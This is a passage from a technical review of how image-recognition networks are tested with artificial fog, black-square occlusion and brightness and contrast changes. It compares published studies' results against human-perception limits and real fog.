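where ρ is the distance in pixels from the centre of the image. The fog is thickest in the middle and thins out towards the corners, whatever the picture shows. They describe this openly as a rule of thumb for degrading images, and they checked it against the data: a drone's position in the frame explained less than 1% of the variation in its apparent size.

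They trained one detector on clear images only and another on an equal mix of clear and foggy ones, three times each, and tested both at β from 0.05 to 0.14 in steps of 0.01. They measured performance by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more of the drones with fewer false alarms. They averaged it over a range of thresholds for how well the predicted box must fit. The last column is calculated from the two formulas at the centre of a full-size frame 1,920 pixels wide.

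| β | Trained on clear images | Trained on clear and foggy images | Contrast left at the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fog | 0.567 | 0.515 | 100% |
| 0.05 | 0.373 | 0.496 | 11% |
| 0.07 | 0.188 | 0.463 | 4.7% |
| 0.09 | 0.088 | 0.408 | 1.9% |
| 0.11 | 0.047 | 0.314 | 0.8% |
| 0.14 | 0.022 | 0.093 | 0.2% |

Training with fog lowered the clear-weather score by 9% but raised the score at every fog level, most at β = 0.09. The test fog used the same formula and the same ten levels as the training fog, so this is the most favourable comparison for the fog-trained detector. Most failures were missed drones. The clear-trained detector found 92% of the drones without fog and 38% at β = 0.07, but its correct boxes fitted about equally well at every level.

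The curve is steepest between β = 0.05 and 0.07, with a drop of about 0.09 for each 0.01 of β. Levy Birkental and colleagues place the steepest single drop between no fog and β = 0.05, but that step is five times as wide as the others, and its drop of 0.194 averages only about 0.04 per 0.01. They also conclude that most of the damage comes early, in light to moderate fog. However, β = 0.05 is not light fog at the centre of the image, where most of the drones are. It leaves 11% of the contrast there, less than half of what the strongest ImageNet-C fog leaves.

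The heaviest fog doesn't test the detector fairly. It leaves only 0.2% of the contrast at the centre of the frame, so black and white there differ by about half a grey level, which rounding can erase. The original boxes still mark where the drone was, but a person couldn't find it in the picture, so a near-zero score at this level isn't evidence of a fault in the network. The fog-trained detector still found a quarter of the drones, presumably those further from the centre, where the formula thins the fog.

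The placement of the fog strongly affects the detector's score because the camera operators kept the drones near the middle of the picture. As a check, the researchers spread the fog evenly over the frame, using the average value of d. At β = 0.14, the clear-trained detector then scored 0.114, five times its score with the original placement. They note that the curve has the same general shape either way, which supports the claim that thicker fog causes the decline. However, the fog level at which the detector becomes useless still depends on the arbitrary choice of where to put the fog.

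The same formula makes β hard to compare between studies, since d grows with the size of the image. At β = 0.05, the centre of an image 640 pixels wide keeps 28% of its contrast, compared with 11% at 1,920 pixels. The formula also prevents a test of whether distant drones disappear first, as they should in real fog, because it gives a small, distant drone no more fog than a large one in the same part of the frame. The detector trained on clear images lost between 96% and 98% of its score on small, medium and large drones alike.

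### The same networks in real fog

None of these scores measures how well the networks would do in real fog. Agnihotri and colleagues looked for a link between scores in artificial and real fog. They used networks that label every pixel of a street scene with a category such as road, car or person, all trained on clear Cityscapes photographs. They scored each network on Cityscapes images with ImageNet-C fog at severity 3, then on photographs of real fog from ACDC, a collection of driving scenes in bad weather and at night.

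If artificial fog were a good stand-in for real fog, networks that did well in one should do well in the other. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.349, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. Squared, that means differences in artificial-fog scores account for about 12% of the differences in real-fog scores. The paper lists 26 combinations of network parts trained on Cityscapes. With about that many independent networks, a true correlation anywhere from roughly zero to 0.65 could have produced this result. Because the designs are related, the estimate is even less certain.

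Scores on ImageNet-C's frost corruption, which lays a photograph of frost over the picture, predicted the real-fog scores better than scores on its fog corruption did, with a correlation of 0.680. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that frost and real fog may change images in moderately similar ways. With so few networks, chance could account for some of the difference. The study tested only artificial fog that ignores distance, so it doesn't show whether the scattering model would have done better.

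Mohamed and Huang did use the scattering model. Their main question was how the number of training images and the variety of artificial fog in them affect a detector, but they also tested whether such training helps in real fog. They trained detectors to find vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists on 270,000 street images from the Waymo Open Dataset. One version saw only clear images, another saw fog with a visibility of 150 metres, and a third saw a mix of visibilities from 50 to 300 metres. In synthetic fog at 150 metres, both fog-trained detectors scored 0.319, and the clear-trained one did noticeably worse than it had in clear weather. The real fog came from Seeing Through Fog, from which they took 1,140 photographs:

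| Training images | Score in real fog (mAP) |
|---|---|
| Waymo, clear | 0.065 |
| Waymo, fog at 150 metres | 0.063 |
| Waymo, mixed fog | 0.059 |
| KITTI, clear | 0.060 |
| KITTI, Multifog version | 0.060 |

Training with artificial fog did not improve performance in real fog, and with the Waymo images it made performance slightly worse. It made no difference with KITTI, another collection of street scenes, where the fog came from a different simulator.

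The fall from 0.319 to about 0.06 cannot all be blamed on the artificial fog, because the real photographs also came from a different part of the world and the clear-trained detector did just as badly on them. A detector that Mohamed and Huang trained on roughly 800 of the real foggy photographs reached 0.255 on others from the same collection. Much of the shortfall may come from unfamiliar roads and an unfamiliar camera. Any benefit from fog training would also be hard to see when scores are near 0.06.

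Hahner, Dai and colleagues had earlier reported a more encouraging result in *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019). They generated 25,000 foggy street scenes entirely by computer. Training on these scenes improved the labelling of real foggy scenes in and around Zurich more than previous methods had, and combining them with the earlier data helped further. This result and Mohamed and Huang's can both be right, since the tasks and street images were different.

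Both are also about training, and artificial fog could teach a network something useful without being a good test. A good test has to make the same networks fail that real fog would. A better check would be to photograph the same streets on clear and foggy days, add fog to the clear pictures with the scattering formula, and compare many networks on the artificial and real fog.

### What the formula leaves out

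In the scattering formula, each foggy pixel depends only on the same pixel in the clear picture and its distance. Light can't spread into neighboring pixels, so a headlight has no halo or glare. The formula also preserves clear-day conditions, so a dry road with hard shadows stays dry and the shadows only get fainter, whereas a road in real fog might be wet and reflect the lamps. The ImageNet-C rule has the same limits because it also works on one pixel at a time.

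The formula also handles camera noise incorrectly. Suppose the camera adds random errors of about 2 levels to every pixel. In the clear picture, the difference of 80 between the car and the road is 40 times the noise. The formula multiplies both the difference and the noise by t, so at 100 metres they shrink to about 11 and 0.3, and the ratio stays at 40. In a real photograph, the fog weakens the light before it reaches the sensor, so the difference still falls to about 11 but the noise stays at about 2, and the ratio drops to only about 5. Rounding to whole levels partly narrows this gap, but distant objects in the artificial picture remain cleaner than they should be. Testers can fix this fairly easily by adding noise after the fog.

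The problem is harder to fix in night scenes. Levy Birkental and colleagues applied the same mid-grey air light to the day and night recordings in the drone videos. They acknowledge that it suits daylight better, and that night frames differ in contrast and sensor noise. They also pooled the day and night results, so their averages may hide different patterns of failure.

Scenes with real and artificial fog can also differ in content. Mohamed and Huang note that fewer vehicles and pedestrians are usually out in fog, but adding artificial fog to an image of a busy sunny street doesn't remove any of them. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026), a review, lists background complexity and scene composition among the reasons why detectors trained on artificial images do worse on real ones.

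## Covering part of the image with black squares

A black square erases one region of the image and leaves every other pixel unchanged, whereas fog weakens detail across the whole image. A network can fail an occlusion test because the square hid something it needed, or because the square itself made another answer more likely. A single wrong answer doesn't show which happened.

### The mask and the fill

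A mask m marks where the square goes. It has one entry per pixel, 1 inside the square and 0 everywhere else. With a fill value v, the test image is

x' = (1 − m)·x + m·v.

A pixel keeps its value x where m is 0 and changes to v where m is 1. For a black square, v is 0 in all three colour channels. *OccRob* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool for proving that occlusion cannot change a network's answer. The paper also allows pixels to be partly covered, for squares whose edges fall between two pixels.

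The effect of "setting the pixels to zero" depends on whether the program does it before or after normalising the image. Suppose the training images have a mean pixel value of 120 and a standard deviation of 60. Normalisation turns a black pixel into (0 − 120)/60 = −2. A zero written after normalisation is equivalent to a pixel value of 120, which is mid-grey. Other testers fill the square with random pixel values, as Zhou and colleagues did in 2014, according to *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016).

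If a network normalises each image by that image's own mean and standard deviation, a black square also changes the input values of the pixels it doesn't cover. In a picture with a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 60, covering a representative half with black lowers the mean to 60 and raises the standard deviation to about 73, so an uncovered pixel of 180 enters the network as 1.63 instead of 1. Filling the square with 120 preserves the mean but lowers the standard deviation to about 42, so the same pixel enters as 1.41.

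### Where the square goes

A square 50 pixels wide covers 5% of a 224-by-224 image. Its top left corner can be in any of 224 − 50 + 1 = 175 columns and 175 rows, which gives 175² = 30,625 positions. Two such squares have nearly 469 million possible pairs of positions.

Suppose a network fails at 1% of the possible positions of a black square, all of them over a dog's face. Ten randomly placed squares will all miss those positions about 90% of the time. The tester would need about 300 random squares for a 95% chance of finding a failure. Trying all 30,625 positions on one photograph takes half a minute at 1,000 images a second, but doing it for the 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take almost 18 days.

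Random placement also covers some parts of the image far more often than others. If the whole square has to fit inside the image, 2,500 positions cover each pixel near the centre, but only one covers each corner pixel.

### A blocked camera and a dirty lens

DeepXplore's two occlusion rules change the picture in small steps rather than simply drawing a black square. An array G, with one entry for each pixel value, guides these changes. Each entry indicates whether raising that value would help the search for a failure, and by how much.

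To simulate a blocked camera, the program chooses a rectangle of m by n pixels anywhere in the image, adds a multiple of G inside it, and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. The entries of G vary from pixel to pixel and can be positive or negative, so the rectangle fills with a pattern and doesn't necessarily turn black. Pei and colleagues say the rectangle represents a lens that someone has covered by accident or on purpose. An attacker's printed sticker might carry a pattern tuned to the network, but a stray leaf would not, so failures in this test are better evidence about attacks than about ordinary obstructions.

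To simulate dirt on the lens, the program picks several tiny patches, each m by m pixels. If the average of G over a patch is above 0, the program sets G to 0 throughout that patch, which leaves the patch unchanged for that step. Pei and colleagues describe this as allowing pixels only to get darker, but the rule as they state it checks only the patch's average, so single pixels could still get lighter.

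Real dirt on a lens is usually far out of focus and shows up as a soft, translucent smudge. A mask with values between 0 and 1 that fade out at the edges would imitate it better than sharp black patches do.

### Finding what a classifier relies on

Researchers covered parts of images before anyone used the method to search for failures. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether a classifier was locating the object or relying on its surroundings. They slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. On a map of these probabilities, low values show which regions the classifier's answer depends on.

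One photograph shows a Pomeranian and a ball. The network classified the image as "pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but as "tennis ball" when the square covered the dog's face and left the ball visible. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature in one of the network's later layers was the lettering on the side, but the class probability depended most on a wheel. These examples come from only three photographs, so they don't show how often classifiers behave this way.

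The size of the square affects the map. *Grad-CAM* (2016), a paper on explaining classifiers' answers, compared squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and described 35 as a good compromise between sharp and smooth results. Covering some parts of the image raised the score of the class under study, perhaps because the square hid evidence for a competing class.

A single square can also miss evidence that appears twice. If either of two visible wheels is enough for the answer "car", covering one wheel doesn't change the answer, so neither wheel appears important on the map. Chockler, Kroening and Sun (2021), in *Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers*, handle this by giving each region a responsibility of 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other regions that the tester must cover first, without changing the answer, so that covering this one does change it. Each wheel has k =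 1, so its responsibility is 1/2.

### Training with erased squares

DeVries and Taylor (2017), in *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout*, used the same operation to train networks. Cutout puts one square of fixed size at a random place in each training image and picks a new place each time the image is used. They recommend centring the pixel values on zero beforehand, which makes a square of zeros roughly the average colour of the training set.

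DeVries and Taylor first covered whatever part of the image had activated the network most strongly, often a head, a leg or a wheel. Randomly placed squares worked just as well, so they kept that simpler method. The square's centre can fall anywhere in the image, so part of the square may extend past the edge. On a 32-by-32 picture, a 16-by-16 square therefore covers between 6% and 25% of the image, and about 19% on average. DeVries and Taylor found that letting the square extend past the edge was critical to good performance, and they suggest that training needs some images that are mostly visible.

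On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Cutout lowered the error of an 18-layer network from 4.72% to 3.99%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best square was only 8 pixels wide, and the error fell from 22.46% to 21.96%. Cutout was designed mainly to prepare networks for hidden objects, but the test images had no squares on them. The results therefore show better accuracy on ordinary pictures, but not how well the networks cope with occlusion, fog or changes in brightness.

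### Blacking out half the picture

Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues blacked out much larger areas in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021). They divided each 224-by-224-pixel ImageNet picture into a 14-by-14 grid and blacked out a random share of the 196 squares. They compared two classifiers of about the same size. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture. DeiT-S is a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into squares, turns each one into a list of numbers called a token, and combines tokens from all over the picture according to their content.

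With half of the squares black, DeiT-S classified 70% of the pictures correctly and ResNet-50 classified 0.1%, which is what guessing at random among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would achieve. The half-covered pictures kept enough information to name most of the objects, so missing information alone can't explain why ResNet-50 failed on nearly all of them. DeiT-B, a larger transformer, classified 37% correctly with 90% of the picture covered.

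The black squares in this test line up exactly with the squares that the transformers use as tokens, so each token is either fully visible or fully black. This may give the transformers an advantage. Naseer and colleagues checked this by shifting the grid and changing its size. The overall pattern held, although one transformer, ViT-L, lost a lot of accuracy when the squares no longer lined up. The gap between the two kinds of network also narrowed considerably on a 4-by-4 grid, where each square is 56 pixels wide. Naseer and colleagues think covering much of a picture with such large squares probably removes every useful cue.

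In another experiment, the researchers shrank each picture to 128 by 128 pixels and put it in a corner of a black 224-by-224 frame. The black filled two thirds of the frame but covered none of the picture. DeiT-S scored 62.9% and ResNet-50 scored 5.4%. The smaller objects may have caused some of ResNet-50's errors, and repeating the test with a grey or patterned frame would help show how many the black caused.

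Zeroing a random 25% of the values that enter ResNet-50's first main block cut accuracy to 0.14%, while zeroing 75% of the values just before its final averaging step left accuracy at 73.57%. The network can evidently work without most of its final features. Zeros near the start do far more damage, presumably because all the later layers process them as if they were part of the picture. These zeros were scattered rather than grouped in squares, so they are only roughly comparable to black patches.

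The results depend on a network's training as well as its design. *MixPro* (2023), which trains vision transformers on mixtures of images, repeated the blackout test and found that DeiT-S did better with this training than with its original training at every level of covering.

### When the square counts as evidence

A filter that responds to edges also responds to the outlines of black squares. Blacking out a random half of the 196 squares creates about 2,900 pixels of boundary between black and picture, while one solid block over half of the picture creates 224.

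In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) tested how black squares affect a network's predictions on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. As the number of squares grew, ResNet-50's predictions became concentrated in a few classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Jain and colleagues call this effect missingness bias, because the missing parts themselves influence the network's predictions. Once a quarter of the picture was black, most of ResNet-50's new predictions were largely unrelated to its original ones.

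A vision transformer allows cleaner removal because the tester can leave out the tokens for the covered squares without filling anything in. The predictions of ViT-S, the transformer in this study, then mostly stayed the same or changed to a related class. When Jain and colleagues used ordinary black squares instead, ViT-S did somewhat worse but still far better than ResNet-50.

The DeiT networks in the earlier comparison had trained on heavily altered images, which might have prepared them for black squares. Jain and colleagues used only random cropping and mirroring to alter the training images for both of their networks, and the transformer was still much less affected by the squares.

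Retraining can overcome the bias in convolutional networks. After Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on images with half of the squares blacked out at random, it kept its original answer much more often than before as they covered more of the picture. ResNet-50's score of 0.1% therefore applies to one way of training it and is not a limit of its design.

Missingness bias also makes some explanations of a network's answers unreliable. LIME, a widely used method, covers many random combinations of regions and estimates how much each region contributes to the answer. In the tests by Jain and colleagues, covering the regions LIME rated most important changed ResNet-50's answers about as fast as covering random ones. If LIME had found the important regions, covering them should have changed the answers faster. A map made with a single sliding square may be less affected, since one small square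 adds few false edges.

### Telling the two failures apart

When a network fails on a partly covered picture, the tester can investigate by changing only the square's fill, changing only its position, or applying the same mask to other pictures.

| Check | If the square hid needed evidence | If the network reacted to the square |
|---|---|---|
| Same place, different fill | Usually wrong with any fill that restores no detail | May become correct with some fills |
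| Same square over plain background | Correct again | May still be wrong |
| Same mask on unrelated pictures | Wrong answers vary with the picture | The same few classes keep appearing |

Changing the square's colour is the weakest of these checks. Jain and colleagues tried the average colour of the dataset, one random colour per image and a random colour for every pixel, and the results closely matched those for black. All of these fills leave an artificial boundary, so a network that fails with black, grey and red squares may still be reacting to the square itself rather than to the loss of what it covers.

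Blurring the region leaves softer edges, and it reduced the bias. However, Jain and colleagues could still roughly recognise pictures they had blurred completely, so a correct answer after blurring might come from the remaining detail. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) recommends blurring or inpainting, in which software fills the gap with plausible scenery. Inpainting might restore part of the object, and the network could then use it to answer correctly.

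Moving the square off the object usually shows more clearly whether a network is reacting to the square itself or to the loss of what it covers. Jain and colleagues blacked out the least important regions first, and ResNet-50's predictions still changed quickly, which suggests a reaction to the squares. But their ranking relied on a rough estimate of how much each region influenced a ResNet-50, and a background can also hold real clues, so a tester should try several positions away from the object.

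Running a second network on the same covered picture also helps. If the second network answers correctly, the picture still contains enough evidence for the label. But the first network may have relied on different evidence that the square hid, so this check works best alongside the others. Both faults can also occur in the same picture.

### Black squares and natural obstacles

A real obstacle, such as a hand or a lamp post, has its own colour, texture and shape. It may even belong to one of the network's classes, and then it adds evidence for a wrong answer, which plain black usually doesn't. However, photographs often contain hands and posts, so the network's training images probably included them but may not have included any sharp black squares. A black square could therefore be a harder or easier test than a real obstacle of the same size.

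Neither Naseer and colleagues nor Jain and colleagues tested their networks on natural obstacles, so their scores can't show how well the networks handle them. In their closest test, Jain and colleagues removed the people from 21,634 everyday photographs and checked whether the networks still listed the same other objects. They blacked out the people for ResNet-50 and left out the matching tokens for the transformer. ResNet-50's list changed more than the transformer's. The removed regions had realistic positions and sizes, but neither network received anything that looked like a real obstacle.

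Chockler and colleagues point out that ImageNet's makers chose pictures in which the object is clearly visible, so the dataset offers little help in testing occlusion. They made a set of partly covered ImageNet photographs, called Photo Bombing, and also used an existing set with partial occlusion. They used both sets to judge how well software explains a classifier's answer, rather than how often the classifier is right.

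A fair comparison of black masks and real obstacles would use two photographs of the same scene, one with an obstacle and one without. The tester would cut a black mask to the obstacle's exact outline and lay it over the same spot in the other photograph. Both images would then hide the same part of the object, so any difference in accuracy would come from what covers that part. A third image, with the mask moved to the background, would show whether the black shape lowers accuracy even when it doesn't cover the object.

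### Whole frames of black

*NavTrust* (Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) tested seven systems that steer a simulated robot through buildings, either by following written directions or by looking for a named object. Its Black-out test imitates a momentary camera failure by randomly replacing entire frames with black, equivalent to a mask that is 1 everywhere. Its Foreign Object test puts a black disc in the centre of the frame to imitate something like a smudge on the lens.

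An entirely black photograph has no correct label for a classifier to predict, but a robot can still act correctly because it may have earlier frames and other sensors to use. The robot passes the test if it reaches its goal.

Three systems that rely on colour images alone (NaVid, Uni-NaVid and PSL) lost 22%, 25% and 27% of their success rate under Black-out. ETPNav and L3MVN also use a depth sensor; ETPNav lost 15% and L3MVN lost nothing. Jiang and colleagues attribute these smaller losses to the depth sensor, which is plausible for ETPNav because it works out its possible next positions from depth readings alone. However, the systems differ in many other ways. The test also blacks out only the colour images, whereas a power failure or a cloth over the robot's head might disable the depth sensor too.

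The black disc lowered the performance of NaVid and Uni-NaVid by about 13% each, roughly half as much as the black frames did. PSL's performance fell 28%, about the same as under Black-out. The disc always covers the centre, so these results don't show how an obstacle elsewhere in the view would affect performance.

Jiang and colleagues also ran two of the systems on a real robot in a laboratory. Without corruption, each reached the goal in 25 steps. Under Black-out, Uni-NaVid failed to arrive and ETPNav needed 52 steps, or 46 after training on corrupted images. The ranking matches the simulation results, but one route in one laboratory is not enough to measure how often either system would fail.

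## How strong a corruption can be before the label fails

If a black square covers the only dog in a photograph, a network that outputs "sofa" has not made a mistake. Any of the four corruptions can hide the labelled object if it is strong enough, and a recorded failure is then no longer evidence of an error.

### Where each change destroys the label

Multiplying every pixel value by 0.01 leaves only four grey levels, from 0 to 3. The picture looks black on an ordinary screen, but software can multiply the values back up and recover a rough outline of the object. Below a factor of about 0.002, every pixel rounds to 0 and all photographs become the same black picture, so no label can be right for all of them. Corruption tests take their labels from people, so the label fails once people can no longer see the object, even if software can still recover its outline.

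At a contrast factor of 0.05, the strongest ImageNet-C setting, an object 40 levels brighter than its background ends up 2 levels brighter. An object 15 levels brighter ends up less than one level brighter, and rounding may erase the difference. A white van on a dark road can therefore stay visible at a setting that makes a grey cat on a grey sofa disappear.

Fog that thickens with distance can hide far objects while near ones stay visible, so a label can fail for one object and hold for another in the same picture. With β at 0.02 per metre, a car that is 80 levels darker than the road in clear air differs from it by less than one level beyond ln(80)/0.02, or about 219 metres. A road sign 30 metres away keeps 55% of its contrast. A fair test of an object detector would drop the car's label beyond 219 metres but keep the sign's.

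Whether the label still holds under a black square depends on the square's size relative to the object. A square 50 pixels wide can hide all of a bird 40 pixels across but only part of a much larger one. A square can also make a different label correct. Handwritten digits in test collections are often white on black, so a black square over the left side of an 8 may leave what looks like a 3. The test would then mark a network wrong for correctly answering "3".

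The limit also depends on how detailed the labels are. Fog may hide the lettering on a police car long before it hides the fact that it is a car.

### How testers choose a severity

Many testers set severities by eye, looking at some altered pictures and increasing the severity only while they can still recognise them. This is quick, but the testers usually know what the pictures show, and they can look for as long as they like.

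Some testers increase the strength of a corruption until a network's accuracy drops. This avoids tests that every network passes, but it is circular if they then use the result to evaluate the same network. Suppose a tester thickens the fog until network A's accuracy falls from 95% to 70%. The 25-point loss reflects where the tester decided to stop. If network B scores 80% in the same fog, part of its lead may exist because the tester chose a setting where A was weak. As networks improve, testers also need stronger fog to lower their accuracy, and this method has no safeguard against making the fog so thick that people fail too.

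The third method is to show altered pictures to people who haven't seen the originals and find the corruption strength at which their answers change. It costs more, and the results apply only to similar pictures and the same task.

*MNIST-C* (Mu and Gilmer, 2019) combined the first two methods. Mu and Gilmer applied 15 corruptions to MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits, and chose severities that lowered the accuracy of convolutional networks but left the digits readable, which they judged by eye. A simple convolutional network scored 99.22% on the unaltered digits, 97.32% on brightened ones and 91.68% in fog. Because Mu and Gilmer chose the severities to cause such drops, the drops alone are weak evidence of how fragile the network is.

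Their retraining results are better evidence that the labels were still valid. After further training on one corruption at a time, the same network scored 99.33% on brightened digits and 99.29% on foggy ones. Nearly all the images must still have contained enough information to identify the digit, though this doesn't prove that a person could read them.

A capsule network, in which neurons work in small groups, scored 99.39% on unaltered digits but 19.67% on brightened ones and 16.31% on foggy ones. Lost information can't explain such low scores, because the simple network read most of the same pictures correctly.

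### When people's answers change

In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues compared people with networks by briefly showing people distorted pictures and asking them to choose a category. Hu and colleagues followed that design for eight kinds of change, including brightness and contrast but not fog or occlusion. About 2,000 people took part online. They saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern meant to limit further processing in the brain, and answered "car" or "not car". For each change, Hu and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of original and altered ImageNet photographs. Five people judged each picture, and nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. Unlike Geirhos and colleagues, Hu and colleagues also collected answers for the originals and covered the full range of strengths.

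Because a setting's effect depends on the picture, they measured the damage to each picture:

Δᵥ = 1 − VIF.

VIF (visual information fidelity) estimates how much of the original picture's visible information survives a change. Δᵥ measures the loss, from 0 when the change is invisible or improves the picture to close to 1 when almost nothing is left. Hu and colleagues sorted the pairs of original and changed pictures by Δᵥ and looked for the value at which people's performance dropped by a statistically significant amount. They repeated the experiment on the small CIFAR-10 pictures for some of the changes.

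| Pictures and change | Accuracy holds up to Δᵥ of | Answers stay the same up to Δᵥ of |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| ImageNet, contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10, brightness | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-10, contrast | 0.63 | 0.86 |

The paper's text also gives 0.8 and 0.86 for brightness on ImageNet, so the exact values are somewhat uncertain. Oddly, for contrast on ImageNet, people's answers began to change at 0.28, but their accuracy held until 0.77. New mistakes and new correct answers could have cancelled out. However, the order is reversed for CIFAR-10, so the 0.28 figure may be mostly chance.

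Some ImageNet-C brightness images are corrupted beyond the point where people can reliably recognize them, so a network may make errors on images that people also struggle with. CIFAR-10-C applies similar corruptions to the smaller CIFAR-10 images, but its contrast changes stop short of the human limit, so it doesn't test the strongest contrast changes that people can still handle.

The limits depend partly on the number of participants, because with more of them a smaller drop would count as significant and the limit would be stricter. "Car or not car" is also an easy question, and people who can still answer it may be unable to tell a taxi from a police car. A measure for the whole picture would work badly for black squares, since a small square can hide the only car while leaving nearly all of the picture intact.

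### Comparing networks with people

Hu and colleagues then tested 13 networks on changes within the human limits. None met the requirements with 95% confidence, but many of the shortfalls were small. Of the six ImageNet networks, ResNet-50 lost the most accuracy under brightness changes, from 99.56% to 99.17%. Among the seven CIFAR-10 networks, the largest drop in accuracy under contrast changes was 8 percentage points.

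The standard is stricter for networks than for people, because the human range of corruption extends until the data show a clear drop in accuracy, whereas a network fails unless the data rule one out. With the formula Hu and colleagues use, a network whose true accuracy didn't change would fail about 95% of the time. The size of each network's accuracy loss is therefore more informative than the fact that all 13 failed.

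Some of the same researchers later collected human data for 14 corruptions in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024). They covered every strength from the original image to the loss of all visible information. The gap between networks and people was larger than earlier work had shown, although networks had already overtaken people on unaltered ImageNet pictures. Some corruptions affected people in similar ways, so testers may not need a separate human experiment for each one. The comparison dates from early 2024, so it doesn't show whether newer networks have closed the gap.

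### How many reported errors are real

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, asked 220 people to label pictures that five automatic tools had made from seed images. A network had given every picture a different label from its seed's. A picture was valid if people could assign it to one of the task's classes, and it kept its label if they chose the seed's class. Two people judged each picture, and the researchers left out those on which the two disagreed about validity.

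Of the five tools, only DeepXplore uses simple lighting and occlusion changes:

| Pictures | Valid | Label kept, among valid pictures | Valid with label kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 81% | 92% | 74% |
| SVHN house numbers | 77% | 79% | 60% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 94% | 85% |

The last column is the product of the other two. By this measure, between 15% and 40% of the errors that DeepXplore reported were not real errors. Its lighting change had turned some pictures almost completely white or black. Riccio and Tonella note that a tool may limit each small step but let the steps add up to a very large change. They suggest limiting the total distance from the seed. For brightness, requiring a minimum contrast would probably work better, because distance is a poor guide to readability.

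Two of the other tools, Sinvad and Feature Perturbations, use generative networks to make new pictures. Feature Perturbations is the work of Dunn and colleagues. The shares of pictures that were valid and kept their label varied much more:

| Pictures | Sinvad | Feature Perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 58% | 53% |
| SVHN house numbers | 8% | 37% |
| ImageNet | 50% | 100% |

The samples are small and have little variety. Each tool made 100 images for each digit dataset, all meant to show a 5, and 20 for ImageNet, all meant to show pizza. The DeepXplore figures also combine lighting and occlusion.

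Riccio and Tonella do not report how people labelled the unaltered seed images, which matters most for the house numbers. Those pictures are small and often blurry, and some include neighbouring digits. DLFuzz, a tool that adds faint noise, preserved the label in only half of its valid house-number pictures. Faint noise is unlikely to make a clear 5 look like another digit, so people may have misread many of the originals too.

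Software did not reliably replace human checking. Riccio and Tonella tried two programs that learn to reproduce the training pictures and reject any picture they reproduce badly. People had agreed on 93 of DeepXplore's MNIST pictures, rejecting 18 and accepting 75. Both programs accepted all 18 that people had rejected. Of the 75 readable pictures, one program rejected 60 and the other rejected 65. A changed background was enough to make the programs reproduce a readable digit badly.

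Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, did a similar study with 364 people, using only generative methods. One method used a diffusion model, which makes a picture by gradually removing noise. With the larger of two starting step sizes, 63 of its 73 reported errors for pizza were valid and kept their label, compared with 46 of 87 for teddy bears and 4 of 95 for house numbers. These totals include pictures whose two assessors disagreed, so the rates aren't directly comparable with those of Riccio and Tonella. The rates also can't be used to estimate the error rate of a brightness or fog test, because a generative method can redraw the object itself.

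### Changing the label along with the picture

In some tasks the tester can update the label when the corruption hides something. Hasan and Peng (2026), in *CrowdCC*, tested 26 networks that count people in photographs of crowds, using 23 corruptions at three severities. They set the severities in four ways, none of which relies on the networks' accuracy:

- They used ordinary camera or transmission settings where these existed, such as exposure for low light.
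- They scaled effects such as blur to the typical distance between neighbouring heads.
- They matched the look of artificial rain and snow to photographs of real weather.
- They reviewed altered training pictures to check that the labelled heads were still visible.

| Corruption | Light | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low light, exposure multiplied by | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Haze, scattering coefficient β | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
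| Foreground objects, coverage | 6% | 15% | 28% |

The foreground objects include poles, railings and banners. Hasan and Peng subtract the heads hidden behind them from the correct count, which removes a median of 16% of all heads. If a banner hides 16 of 100 people, the correct answer becomes 84. They also divide the average error by the share of heads that remain, because smaller crowds tend to produce smaller errors. In this example, an average error of 10 people becomes 10 / 0.84, or 11.9.

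In CrowdCC, the correct count stays the same after haze is added, even if the haze completely hides a distant head. The review of training pictures should have ruled out settings where this happens often, but it didn't check every head in the 2,432 test pictures. Haze raised the networks' errors by 84% on average, and some of that increase may come from heads that nobody could see. Cast shadows raised errors by 11.5%. Hasan and Peng warn that corruptions at the same severity level aren't necessarily equally difficult, so this comparison depends partly on the settings they chose.

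### When a network is too invariant

A network that still counts 100 people after a banner has hidden 16 of them is excessively invariant, meaning that its output stays the same when the correct answer changes. Most corruption tests can't detect this fault, because an unchanged answer counts as a success. A network that answers "car" to every picture would pass every test of whether its predictions stay the same, and its accuracy would be no lower in fog than in clear weather. Its low accuracy on unaltered pictures would reveal the problem.

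In the MNIST-C paper, Mu and Gilmer cite earlier work on a network trained to resist pixel perturbations. The network in effect treats every pixel above about half brightness as white and every pixel below it as black. This works well on ordinary MNIST pictures, where nearly all pixels are close to black or white and a small change rarely moves one across the threshold. But if the background were brightened from 0 to 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, with the digit left at 1, the network would treat the whole picture as white and couldn't distinguish a 3 from an 8.

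One network scored 44.64% on the brightened digits. Another network trained against pixel perturbations scored 10.36%, about what it would get by giving the same answer to every picture. The brightness test revealed the problem only because the digits had different labels. If the tester had used only pictures of one digit, a network that always answered with that digit would have scored 100%.

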